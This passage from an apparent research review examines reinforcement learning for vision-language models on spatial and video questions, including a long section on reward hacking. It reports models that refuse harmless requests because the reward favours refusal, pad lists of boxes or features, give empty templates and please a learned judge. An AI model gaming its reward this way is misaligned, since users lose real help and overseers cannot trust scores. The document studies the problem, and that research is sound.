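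The results fit this explanation. Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the share of answers that were correct and unchanged by shuffling fell by 31 points, but the share that were correct and depended on the order rose by only 10. The other 21 points became errors. Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$, 13 points became order-dependent correct answers and 27 became errors. More than two thirds of the 55% of answers still correct at $\lambda=2$ did not change after shuffling, so by Xu's own measure most of the "vision-grounded core" still relies on a shortcut.

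How much harm the penalty does depends on how many questions require the frame order. In *Lost in Time* (2024), a model scored 79.0% on NExT-QA, and shuffling the frames lowered its score by only 0.5 points. It scored 71.3% from a single random frame and 47.6% from text alone. Xu selected questions about the order of events, which should depend on frame order more than the average NExT-QA question does. But the model gave the same answer to about three quarters of them before the shortcut had supposedly formed.

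NExT-QA is not unusual in this respect. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two models kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. Even a question about order may be answerable from shuffled frames. If some frames show a whole cake and others show slices, a viewer can work out which came first. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) also notes that the answer may still be recoverable after shuffling, and recommends testing models with no frames at all as well. Without that test, an unchanged answer does not show that a model is ignoring the video, because shuffled frames still contain every object.

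A fairer penalty would apply only to questions that depend on the order of the frames. One way to find them is the test in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which classifies a question as temporal if GPT-4o or Gemini-1.5-Pro answers it correctly with the frames in order but incorrectly after they are shuffled.

*Video-R1* (2025) avoids rewarding errors by giving a bonus instead of a penalty. It compares a group of answers to the ordered video with a group of answers to the shuffled video. According to *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each correct answer to the ordered video earns an extra 0.3 if the ordered group is correct at least as often as the shuffled group. A correct answer therefore never earns less than a wrong one.

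But GRPO can cancel this bonus. If correctness is the only other part of the reward that varies, the bonus raises the reward for every right answer in the group from 1 to 1.3 and leaves the wrong ones at 0. This multiplies all the rewards by 1.3, which does not change the advantages. The bonus can affect training only when another part of the reward, such as format or length, also varies.

### Early and late penalties

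Xu also tested when a penalty works best by training the model for 50 more steps with $\lambda=1$ from each of three points in the unpenalised run. When the penalty began before the sharp rise in unchanged answers, their share fell to 60%. When it began during the rise, the share ended at about 74% to 78%, and when it began afterwards, the share stayed between about 78% and 88%.

GRPO may explain part of this difference. Late in the unpenalised run, most answers are correct and unchanged. If all the answers in a group are like that, the penalty gives them all 0, and the group provides no training signal. A policy that still varies its answers can learn more from the same penalty.

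The evidence for a critical early period is also weaker than it appears from these three runs. In the main run with $\lambda=1$, the penalty applied from the start, yet the share of unchanged answers still rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. The fall shows that a penalty can reverse the rise given more than 50 steps. Xu presents the work as a case study of one model and one kind of penalty.

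### Blank images and spatial questions

Li, Wan and colleagues (*ProSR*, 2026) looked for shortcuts in spatial reasoning. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on about 22,000 examples of written reasoning, then ran GRPO on 44,500 spatial questions. To test the model, they asked it 480 questions twice, once with the real images and once with blank images of the same size.

With blank images, the model answered 36.9% of the questions correctly after SFT and 53.5% after plain GRPO. Its reasoning with blank images also became more like its reasoning with real ones. Li and colleagues call this spurious grounding, because the model writes as if it were describing an image even though the image makes little difference.

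The second problem they found is tail instability, in which the model becomes less certain towards the end of its reasoning. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They compared average entropy in the last 30% of the reasoning with that in the middle 40%, and found a marked rise in 0.4% of responses after SFT and 17.9% after plain GRPO.

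ProSR adds a penalty for each problem. For the first, the model answers each training question once more with a blank image. If the answer matches that of a response to the real image, the program compares how entropy rose and fell in the two. It stretches both sequences to the same length and scales each to add up to 1, giving $z_t$ for the real image and $z^\varnothing_t$ for the blank one. The similarity is

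$$s=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_t\left|z_t-z^\varnothing_t\right|$$

The penalty is 0 up to a similarity of 0.4, then rises linearly to its maximum at a similarity of 1. With a weight of 0.1, a similarity of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for late uncertainty also has a weight of 0.1.

These weights avoid the main flaw in Xu's reward. A correct answer in the right format earns 1.2 before penalties and at least 1.0 after them, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.2. The penalties therefore matter most in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

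Li and colleagues tested each penalty separately. Accuracy is an average over five spatial benchmarks, and the other columns come from the 480 questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image | Late rise in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.8% | 38.5% | 0.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 64.0% | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| GRPO + blank-image penalty | 67.1% | 43.8% | 10.8% |
| GRPO + late-uncertainty penalty | 66.4% | 52.3% | 5.3% |
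| Both penalties (ProSR) | 69.3% | 33.8% | 0.2% |

With both penalties, accuracy on blank images fell to 32.1%, which is about chance level on two of the benchmarks. Accuracy with real images was 5.3 points higher than with plain GRPO. Unlike Xu's penalty, these made the model more sensitive to the image without reducing its accuracy.

The gain was 12.8 points on MindCube-Tiny and 5.9 on SPAR-Bench, both of which also supplied some of the training questions, but it averaged 2.6 points on the other three benchmarks. Reducing shortcuts cannot explain all of the gain, since the late-uncertainty penalty raised accuracy by 2.4 points while the share of unchanged answers fell only slightly.

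The evidence for spurious grounding is also limited because the 480 questions come from the same pool as the training data, and Li and colleagues do not say whether they kept the two apart. Based on the paper's breakdown of the results, the model trained with plain GRPO answered about 84% of these questions correctly with images, compared with an average of 64.0% on the benchmarks. The model may have memorised some of the answers, which would also raise its accuracy on blank images. Repeating the blank-image test on the benchmarks would help separate memorised answers from more general shortcuts.

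A model could also avoid the blank-image penalty without making more use of the image, by changing the pattern of its uncertainty or by answering differently whenever the image is blank. Li and colleagues accept that entropy is only a proxy for the use of visual evidence. The higher benchmark scores are better evidence that the model did not just learn to evade the penalty.

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) hides only the most informative parts of an image. The model's answers are then plausible guesses based on what remains, and training discourages the model from giving those answers when it can see the whole image. The paper reports that this method scores higher than strong RLVR baselines on several reasoning benchmarks.

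## What makes reward hacking more or less severe?

A model can earn reward without doing the task, for example by using a visual shortcut or padding a list of boxes. How much it does this depends partly on the reward, but also on the model's size, the training algorithm and how far training lets the model move from its starting point.

In their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to compression. A goal such as working out the layout of a room has many aspects, but a reward reduces them all to one number, so behaviours as different as a lucky guess and careful work can get the same score.

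The survey adds two factors that make this worse. Optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where the score is least reliable. A policy and a learned judge that adapt to each other during training can also develop shared blind spots. The survey calls this account the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It mostly organises known cases, but it also makes the testable prediction that hacking should get worse as models become more capable.

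### A controlled experiment

Yao and colleagues tested that prediction, among others, by varying the reward, model size, data and algorithm. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. In their main task, which concerns safety rather than spatial reasoning, the model receives an image and a request, and has to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. A smaller set of experiments uses questions about charts.

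The simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, checks whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot". The answer-aware reward changes these scores, halves them, and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer:

| Request | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2.5 |
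| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

(The answer-aware scores are those before halving.)

The outcome-only reward is much cruder than the outcome rewards used for spatial questions because it does not depend on whether an answer is right. It also favours refusal by design. A model that cannot tell whether a request is dangerous gets a higher reward on average by refusing once the chance of danger exceeds one third.

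A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judges the results. It sees the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer. Yao and colleagues report three main measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Hacking rate | Answers that the judge labels as hacking |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same, but only among questions where the trained model's answer earns more reward than the SFT model's |
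| Worse rate | Answers that the judge scores below the SFT model's answer to the same question |

Reward hacking can be divided into three kinds, which can overlap. In decision hacking, the model makes the wrong choice because it earns a higher reward, such as refusing a harmless request. In evidence hacking, the model mentions objects to earn the reward for visual evidence but doesn't base its answer on them. SpatialThinker's surplus boxes were similar. In reward-form hacking, the model gives the same empty template for every input.

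The newly rewarded failure rate is meant to separate failures that reinforcement learning creates from those the model already had. It was higher than the overall hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models with both rewards, so hacking was more common where the reward had risen. But the measure can include cases where the SFT model's answer was also a hack. If both models refuse a harmless request and the trained model does so more briefly, the refusal counts as newly rewarded even though the SFT model also refused. The worse rate is stronger evidence of damage because it compares the two answers directly.

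### Model size and the reward

Hacking fell with size, and the answer-aware reward reduced it at every size:

| Model | Outcome-only: hacking | Answer-aware: hacking | Answer-aware: worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

With 320 test questions, each hacking rate has a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. Under the outcome-only reward, most of the improvement had occurred by 8B parameters, and quadrupling the model size from there made almost no difference.

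The 32B model trained on the outcome-only reward hacked in 18.3% of cases, but 54.9% of its answers were worse than the SFT model's, so at least a third got worse without counting as hacks. Its average score fell by 0.64 points on the judge's 10-point scale. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose by 0.22 points, although about a quarter of the answers still got worse. Some of these declines may be noise in the judge's scores. Comparing two sets of answers from the same SFT model would have shown how much.

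Yao and colleagues attribute much of the hacking to the extra reward for refusing dangerous requests. But GRPO should cancel most of that bias on clear-cut questions, because its rescaling produces about the same advantages whether the reward gap is 6 points or 3.

A length penalty of 0.01 per word may have done more harm. When every response to a harmless request is an answer, they all get 1.5 for the decision, so their rewards usually differ only because of length. A correct 100-word explanation scores 0.60, while "The picture shows something on a table" scores 1.53. Both scores include a 0.1 bonus for exceeding five words. GRPO would reinforce the vague answer. This would produce many non-refusals that are less helpful than before, which fits the high worse rate at 32B.

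Hacking fell as model size increased, but this is only weak evidence against the survey's prediction. The survey is about strong optimisation and hacks that take skill, such as manipulating a judge or rewriting the tests. Refusing a request takes no skill, so a small model can discover this hack as easily as a large one. The training was also light, at five passes through 649 examples.

### Ambiguous inputs

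Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate with both rewards. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. With the answer-aware reward, it rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points across the four model sizes.

These averages understate the effect because only 182 of the 512 questions in the larger test are ambiguous. If the 2B model's hacking rate on the other questions stayed the same, its rate on the ambiguous ones must have been about 58% with the outcome-only reward and 40% with the answer-aware reward.

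Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to flaws in the reward rather than to the difficulty of the questions. That fits the outcome-only reward, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. But the answer-aware reward favours answering, and the increase under it was almost as large at 2B. Difficulty probably contributes, and the judge may too, because it has to decide whether a refusal was unnecessary when the right response is unclear. The ambiguous condition also changed the training data and the test together, so the results do not show whether training on ambiguous examples makes a model hack more on clear-cut questions.

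### Checkers that are easy to satisfy

One might expect a reward that also checks the visual evidence to reduce hacking further. Yao and colleagues added such a check to the answer-aware reward. Another model had listed the objects, people and actions visible in each training image, about 19 items on average, and a response earned

$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed items mentioned}}{\text{all listed items}}}$$

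at half weight. There was also a penalty for content words that appeared in neither this list nor the reference answer. Naming 4 of 16 items adds 0.375 to the reward, whatever the response says about them. "The knife is left of the plate" and "The plate is left of the knife" earn the same.

The keyword check made hacking slightly more common at every size:

| Model | Answer-aware | With keyword check |
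|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction. Their implications for invented evidence are less clear, because four of the five criteria in the judge's instructions concern refusals or excessive caution, and the fifth concerns generic or irrelevant answers. None covers false claims about the image, so the keyword check could have changed the number of such claims without much effect on the hacking rate.

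On chart questions, the team replaced the keyword check with a model that judged whether the image supported the response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the checker is. This is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B also both judged responses during training and later measured the hacking, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that this model rates favorably.

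*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a text-only task for which a program can compute the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score is mainly the F1 of the features named.

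They trained the model for 150 steps on the true score and on several flawed substitutes:

| Reward | True score after training | Features named, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.84 and 0.91 | 5.3 to 3.9 and 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Judge that reads off the named features | 0.87 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
| Correct decision only | 0.71 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Recall only | 0.69 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 | 6.0 to 7.5 and 5.1 to 8.6 |

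(The model scored 0.73 before reinforcement learning. Rows with two results had two runs.)

The recall reward led to the padding that VideoChat-R1's captions had avoided. The last reward in the table could also be earned by padding, because a response that names every feature always gives enough information to determine the decision. Rewarding only the decision caused a different problem. Nearly every response got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal.

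The judge did no measurable damage. It ranked the worse of two explanations higher in only 9% of test pairs, and on average scored explanations slightly too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that checkers that overrate answers did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that underrate them, after allowing for how often each checker misranked answers and how many training steps gave a signal. Overrating a behaviour draws the policy towards it, while underrating mostly wastes good answers.

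The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the team repeated the experiment with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the last reward in the table was also much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22, and the team tried five times to explain the difference without success. The result for the judge comes from a single run.

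### The training algorithm

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using an extreme reward that does not depend on the image or the request. It gives +5 for one exact sentence of refusal, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also penalizes responses longer than 15 words. The best policy under this reward is to answer every request with that exact refusal.

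| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, and Yao and colleagues think this explains the difference. Suppose one of eight short responses contains the exact sentence and the other seven get −1:

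| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One +5, seven −1 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +6.00 and −0.86 |
| One +0.5, seven −0.1 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.60 and −0.09 |

With the extreme reward, RLOO reinforces the refusal more than twice as strongly as GRPO does. But if the reward were ten times smaller, as in the second row, GRPO would reinforce the refusal more strongly. The explanation therefore supports using GRPO when a flawed reward is very large, but not the paper's general advice that GRPO is the safest choice. Most spatial rewards lie between 0 and about 3, where GRPO's rescaling can turn small flaws into large advantages.

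The two algorithms also applied the KL penalty differently, with RLOO subtracting it from the reward and GRPO keeping it separate. Both used a weight of 0.04, which made the penalty weaker relative to RLOO's larger advantages. GRPO was also the slowest to raise its reward, so its hacking rate may have been lower partly because it had optimized the reward less by the time training stopped.

RLOO's hacking rate may have reached its maximum. A model that refuses everything is right to refuse the dangerous requests, so its hacking rate cannot exceed roughly the share of harmless ones. The paper does not report that share for this test, but a rate of 67–68% at every size is consistent with such a limit.

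DAPO's improvement with size is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think help larger models keep their answers varied. But they list a single limit of 0.2, without the higher upper limit that DAPO normally uses.

### Staying near the starting model

The survey also recommends limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point, as the KL penalty does. Batra and colleagues tested this on spatial questions by training SpatialThinker-3B with a KL penalty, with no penalty, and with a chi-squared penalty, which measures distance differently. The scores are for CV-Bench:

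| Penalty | 2D questions | 3D questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 71.0 | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| None | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Chi-squared | 69.1 | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The KL penalty helped only with 3D questions, which ask about depth and distance, where it raised the score by 3.8 points. The percentages are consistent with 600 questions of each type, which would give each 3D score a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gain is therefore probably real, though each version had only one run.

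Batra and colleagues measured accuracy but not hacking, so their experiment does not confirm their claim that the penalty prevents the model from over-optimising the reward. The reward already included the count score and the gate that had stopped the earlier collapse, so there may have been little hacking left to prevent. The penalty could have helped just by making training more stable.

Batra and colleagues' chi-squared penalty may have been too strong, and a lower weight might have done better. They gave the KL and chi-squared penalties the same weight, 0.01, but chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. By the usual definitions, raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 24. The result therefore may not count against Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which uses a form of chi-squared divergence.

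Staying near the starting model helps only if that model seldom hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the initial share of hacks while keeping the checker and its initial acceptance rate the same. When the share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. At 0.3, both rose at first, but then correctness fell while acceptance kept rising. At 0.5, correctness fell from the start. A trainer could therefore learn something about the risk by sampling answers before training and checking how many of the high-scoring ones are wrong.

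### More detailed and stricter rewards

Since the survey attributes hacking to compression, one of its main remedies is to score more aspects of a response separately. But when Batra and colleagues used rewards that covered every detail, accuracy sometimes dropped partway through training, and the models drifted towards template-like answers that scored well on each component. They give no figures for this, but the keyword check in the safety experiment suggests the same problem. An extra component helps only if it is hard to satisfy without doing the task.

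The survey also describes several fixes specific to bounding boxes. Some models learned to draw a box around the whole image, or to shrink it to a single pixel, because their reward counted hits regardless of box size. GUI-G1, a model that locates buttons and other items on a screen, adds a penalty based on box size. VLM-R1 penalises redundant boxes, much as SpatialThinker's count reward does.

Vision-R1 instead raises the IoU a box needs to earn a reward as training proceeds. If the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, a box with an IoU of 0.6 earns the reward early on but not later, so the model must predict tighter boxes to keep earning it. Jiao and colleagues' reward for numerical answers tightens in a similar way. If the threshold rises before the model can reach it, every box in a group fails and GRPO gets no learning signal.

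## Do the gains carry over to new scenes and tasks?

Even with a reward that resists hacking, a model can improve only on questions like those in its training data. SpaceR was tested on VSI-Bench in rooms it had not seen, but most of the question types were the same as in its training data. A puzzle about Lego bricks differs much more from the photographs SpatialThinker was trained on than VSI-Bench does from SpaceR's training data.

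The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning "generalizes, while SFT memorizes". Other teams have drawn conclusions similar to theirs.

### SpatialThinker on twelve tests

Batra and colleagues tested SpatialThinker on six spatial benchmarks and six broader ones they call real-world tests. They compared it with models trained on the same set of about 7,000 questions using SFT or plain GRPO. The table gives average scores, gains over the untrained model in percentage points, and scores on Lego Puzzles, a separate test of reasoning about brick assemblies.

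| Model | All twelve | Spatial gain | Real-world gain | Lego Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 64.0 | – | – | 35.8 |
| 7B, SFT | 65.2 | +0.3 | +2.9 | 36.6 |
| 7B, plain GRPO | 68.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | 29.7 |
| SpatialThinker-7B | 71.2 | +8.3 | +5.2 | 37.7 |
| 3B, untrained | 57.3 | – | – | 29.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 60.8 | +2.3 | +5.9 | 34.7 |
| 3B, plain GRPO | 62.2 | +4.3 | +6.0 | 27.0 |
| SpatialThinker-3B | 66.3 | +9.3 | +8.5 | 33.9 |

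(The individual 7B scores average 67.5 for plain GRPO and 70.7 for SpatialThinker, slightly less than the paper's figures, but the gap is the same.)

Plain GRPO clearly beat SFT on the spatial tests but not on the real-world ones. Much of the real-world gain comes from HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with what an image shows. The 7B model's score on it rose from 52.9% to 66.2% with SFT and to 66.4% with SpatialThinker's training. On the other five real-world tests, SFT and plain GRPO each gained an average of 0.7 points, and SpatialThinker gained 3.7.

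SFT produced only a small spatial gain, but it had large and opposite effects on counting and distance questions. On CV-Bench, it cut the 7B model's counting accuracy from 55.9% to 33.3% but raised its distance accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, higher than with plain GRPO or SpatialThinker. The 3B model showed the same pattern. SFT therefore taught a spatial skill that carried over to new questions, but it damaged another.

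On Lego Puzzles, plain GRPO made both the 3B and 7B models worse. SpatialThinker improved on the untrained models, but it beat SFT by only 1.1 points at 7B and trailed it by 0.8 at 3B. On BLINK Multi-View, which requires combining several views of a scene, plain GRPO raised the 7B model from 44.4% to 51.9%, while SFT left it at 44.4%. SpatialThinker scored 52.6%. The percentages imply 133 questions, so it answered one more correctly than plain GRPO did.

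Some of the twelve tests also share an image source with the training data. SpatialThinker's training photographs come from Visual Genome, which took its images from COCO. 3DSRBench and part of CV-Bench use COCO images too, so some photographs may appear in both training and testing, though with different questions.

### SpaceR and SVQA-R1 on less familiar questions

Ouyang and colleagues also tested SpaceR on three general video benchmarks: Video-MME, TempCompass and LongVideoBench.

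| Training | VSI-Bench | STI-Bench | SPAR-Bench | Video-MME | TempCompass | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 56.3 | 71.1 | 53.5 |
| SFT | 41.6 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no maps | 43.9 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 56.9 | 71.9 | 52.8 |
| SpaceR | 45.6 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 54.6 |

The untrained model answered the spatial questions directly, while SpaceR reasoned before answering. This difference explains little of the gain, because SpaceR did almost as well when it answered directly.

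The model trained without maps made almost all of its gain on VSI-Bench, whose questions resemble its training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the damage that SFT did on STI-Bench, but much transfer came only with the map mechanism. One plausible reason it did less damage is that GRPO reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas SFT pushes the model towards text it might never have written.

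The size of the STI-Bench gap is uncertain because *ReSTI* found errors in that test's stored answers. SpaceR's 4.3-point lead over SFT on SPAR-Bench does not depend on those answers.

SVQA-R1 transferred less well. Wang and Ling tested it on 5,000 questions from OpenSpaces, which was not used in training. The same software, VQASynth, generated both OpenSpaces and the training questions, so the test questions differ only moderately from the training ones. The table compares SVQA-R1 with the untrained model given the same prompt to think before answering.

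| Measure | Test like the training data | OpenSpaces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to GPT-4o | 45.3% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 31.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 39.9% → 58.3% | 29.9% → 39.4% |
| Distances within a factor of two | 11.3% → 23.7% | 3.8% → 14.4% |

The overall gain of 15 points disappeared on OpenSpaces, although yes-or-no and distance answers each improved by about 10 points. If the scores are comparable, accuracy on the other questions must have fallen.

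Even after training, the yes-or-no score is below the 50% expected from random guessing on balanced questions. Wang and Ling count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the label, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning the expected wording.

The SVQA-R1 paper also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the 101 distance questions in Q-Spatial++. The model trained with reinforcement learning got 59 right. The SFT model got 38 right, fewer than the 49 the untrained model got when it answered without reasoning first. A model given SFT on written reasoning got 28 right.

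### Does reinforcement generalise while imitation memorises?

In these three projects, reinforcement learning usually transferred better than SFT on the same questions, but the compared models often differed in more than the training algorithm.

Batra and colleagues' SFT baseline used Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of 16 million weights, their setting would train only 64,000 added weights, or 0.4% as many. Their reinforcement learning runs updated every weight, including those in the vision encoder. The SFT model was also trained on answers without reasoning, while the GRPO models were trained to reason before answering.

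Small adapters limit what a model can forget as well as what it can learn, so using LoRA for SFT does not necessarily favour reinforcement learning. Training the whole model with SFT on written reasoning, or running GRPO with the same adapters, would give a fairer comparison.

SFT can transfer well when its data are broad. In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 4.1 million spatial examples covering 19 tasks. About 65% of the examples used single images, 33% several images and 2% video. In an ablation with the 3B model, adding only the single-image data raised its VSI-Bench score from 29.6% to 38.7%, even though the benchmark asks about videos. More than half of that gain came from examples about object sizes, depth and distance.

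SFT therefore doesn't always make a model memorise. SpaceR's SFT run used much narrower data, mostly questions about scanned rooms built from seven templates, and the model became worse at other kinds of questions.

Reinforcement learning can also produce a large gain that barely transfers. In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 questions that combine up to three conditions, such as an object's colour, its position and its distance from something else. The reward depended on the format, the answer and a box around the object.

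| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopSpatial | 37.8 | 62.9 | +25.1 |
| BLINK | 82.5 | 85.3 | +2.8 |
| SpatialMQA | 39.6 | 41.1 | +1.5 |
| OmniSpatial | 42.7 | 43.9 | +1.2 |
| VSI-Bench | 62.8 | 63.2 | +0.4 |
| 3DSRBench | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |

The average gain on the five outside tests was 1.2 points, about a twentieth of the gain on the project's own test. One possible reason is that the model learned which viewpoint to answer from without becoming much better at judging distance or depth. Half of the MultihopSpatial questions ask about the scene from the viewpoint of someone in it, and the untrained model answered only 21% of these correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that consistently answers from the camera's viewpoint could gain a lot by learning to switch.

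Lee and colleagues also used the model as the starting point for a robot controller. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.75 to 3.98. On LIBERO, another robot test, success rose from 35.8% to 40.0%. This is the most distant transfer in these experiments, and it is encouraging because the training questions involved no robot actions. Lee and colleagues did not compare this controller with one built from an SFT version of the model, so their results don't establish whether the benefit depends on reinforcement learning.

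### The same models in other teams' tests

Researchers usually test their own models with their own prompts and software. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning. Two of them, SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, were built for spatial reasoning.

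| Test | Untrained | SpaceR | ViGoRL-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| CV-Bench | 78.6 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Spatial-MM, one or two objects | 70.0 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Spatial-MM, several steps | 61.2 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| WhatsUp | 96.9 | 96.8 | 94.4 |
| Average | 72.4 | 71.6 | 71.3 |

With normal prompting, none of the five reinforcement-trained models had a higher average than the untrained one. SpaceR answered 21 fewer of the 309 multi-step questions correctly than the untrained model did, although such questions should suit models trained to reason. When Zhao and colleagues added a dummy thinking section so that SpaceR would skip its reasoning, it answered 19 more correctly. ViGoRL-Spatial's average also rose without reasoning, to 73.5, slightly above the untrained model's.

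Yang, Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern for SpaceR. It beat the model it was trained from by 4.6 points on VSI-Bench, but the two were nearly equal on CV-Bench and 3DSRBench. On MMSI-Bench, which requires reasoning across several images, SpaceR scored 20.1% and the starting model scored 25.9%. SpaceR's score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Answers in the wrong format could be part of the reason.

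Differences between testing procedures can be as large as the gains from training. Three teams report very different scores for the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Team | CV-Bench | 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | 68.6 | 48.4 |
| Yang, Zhu and colleagues | 75.4 | 53.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 78.6 | 55.3 |

After training, SpatialThinker-7B scored 78.2% on CV-Bench, slightly below the score Zhao and colleagues measured for the untrained model. The teams may have used different prompts, image sizes or ways of averaging, so this comparison does not show whether training helped. SpatialThinker's lead over plain GRPO is more trustworthy because Batra and colleagues measured both. But part of the gain they measured over the untrained model may have come from recovering ability that their prompt suppressed.

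The untrained 7B model's reported scores on VSI-Bench also vary. *Visual Spatial Tuning* gives 32.7% in one table and 38.9% in another, and Ouyang and colleagues report 34.4%.

### Misleading text

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether false text could override the evidence in the image. They either placed a false caption before the question or began the model's reasoning with a false statement and let the model continue. In an example from the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, the question is where a cat is relative to a sofa, and the caption wrongly puts the cat on the left.

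Accuracy fell substantially for the open models in both tests, but somewhat less when the false statement included a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong". The captions contradicted the image, though some trust in a caption is reasonable. Adding "I'm not sure" as an answer option generally lowered accuracy further. Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made similar mistakes but lost less accuracy.

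SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial were less affected by false reasoning than some of the other models. They still gave the correct option a fairly high probability, whereas for Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker it fell close to zero. SpaceR's original probability for the correct option also predicted whether it would still answer correctly when given false reasoning. When a question it still answered correctly is paired with one it then got wrong, the first had the higher original probability about 95% of the time, compared with 64% for Vision-R1.

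But SpaceR may have resisted false reasoning partly because its answers depended little on its own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check whether each final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. The models that best resisted false reasoning had answers that matched least often, even on unaltered questions. This fits SpaceR's results on VSI-Bench, where reasoning barely changed its score.

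To see how this develops, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. As the model's accuracy rose, its answers matched its reasoning less often. They then added true or false captions, or true or false opening thoughts, to 40% of the training questions. The model became almost as accurate with false captions as without them, but it improved less with false opening thoughts, and the inconsistency remained. Rewarding consistency fixed that problem, but combining this reward with the altered questions made training unstable. These runs had no KL penalty, so it is unclear whether keeping the model closer to its starting point would have helped.

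Adding 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams improved accuracy on most of the spatial tests. The gain carried over from a different subject, but it may not come from better vision, since Ye and colleagues got about half of their geometry gain by training on grey canvases.

### Questions that do not need the video

Visual shortcuts can also produce gains on new rooms. To reduce this problem, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* created VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, concentrating on those a model could answer without the video. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions before and after training on 10,000 similar questions.

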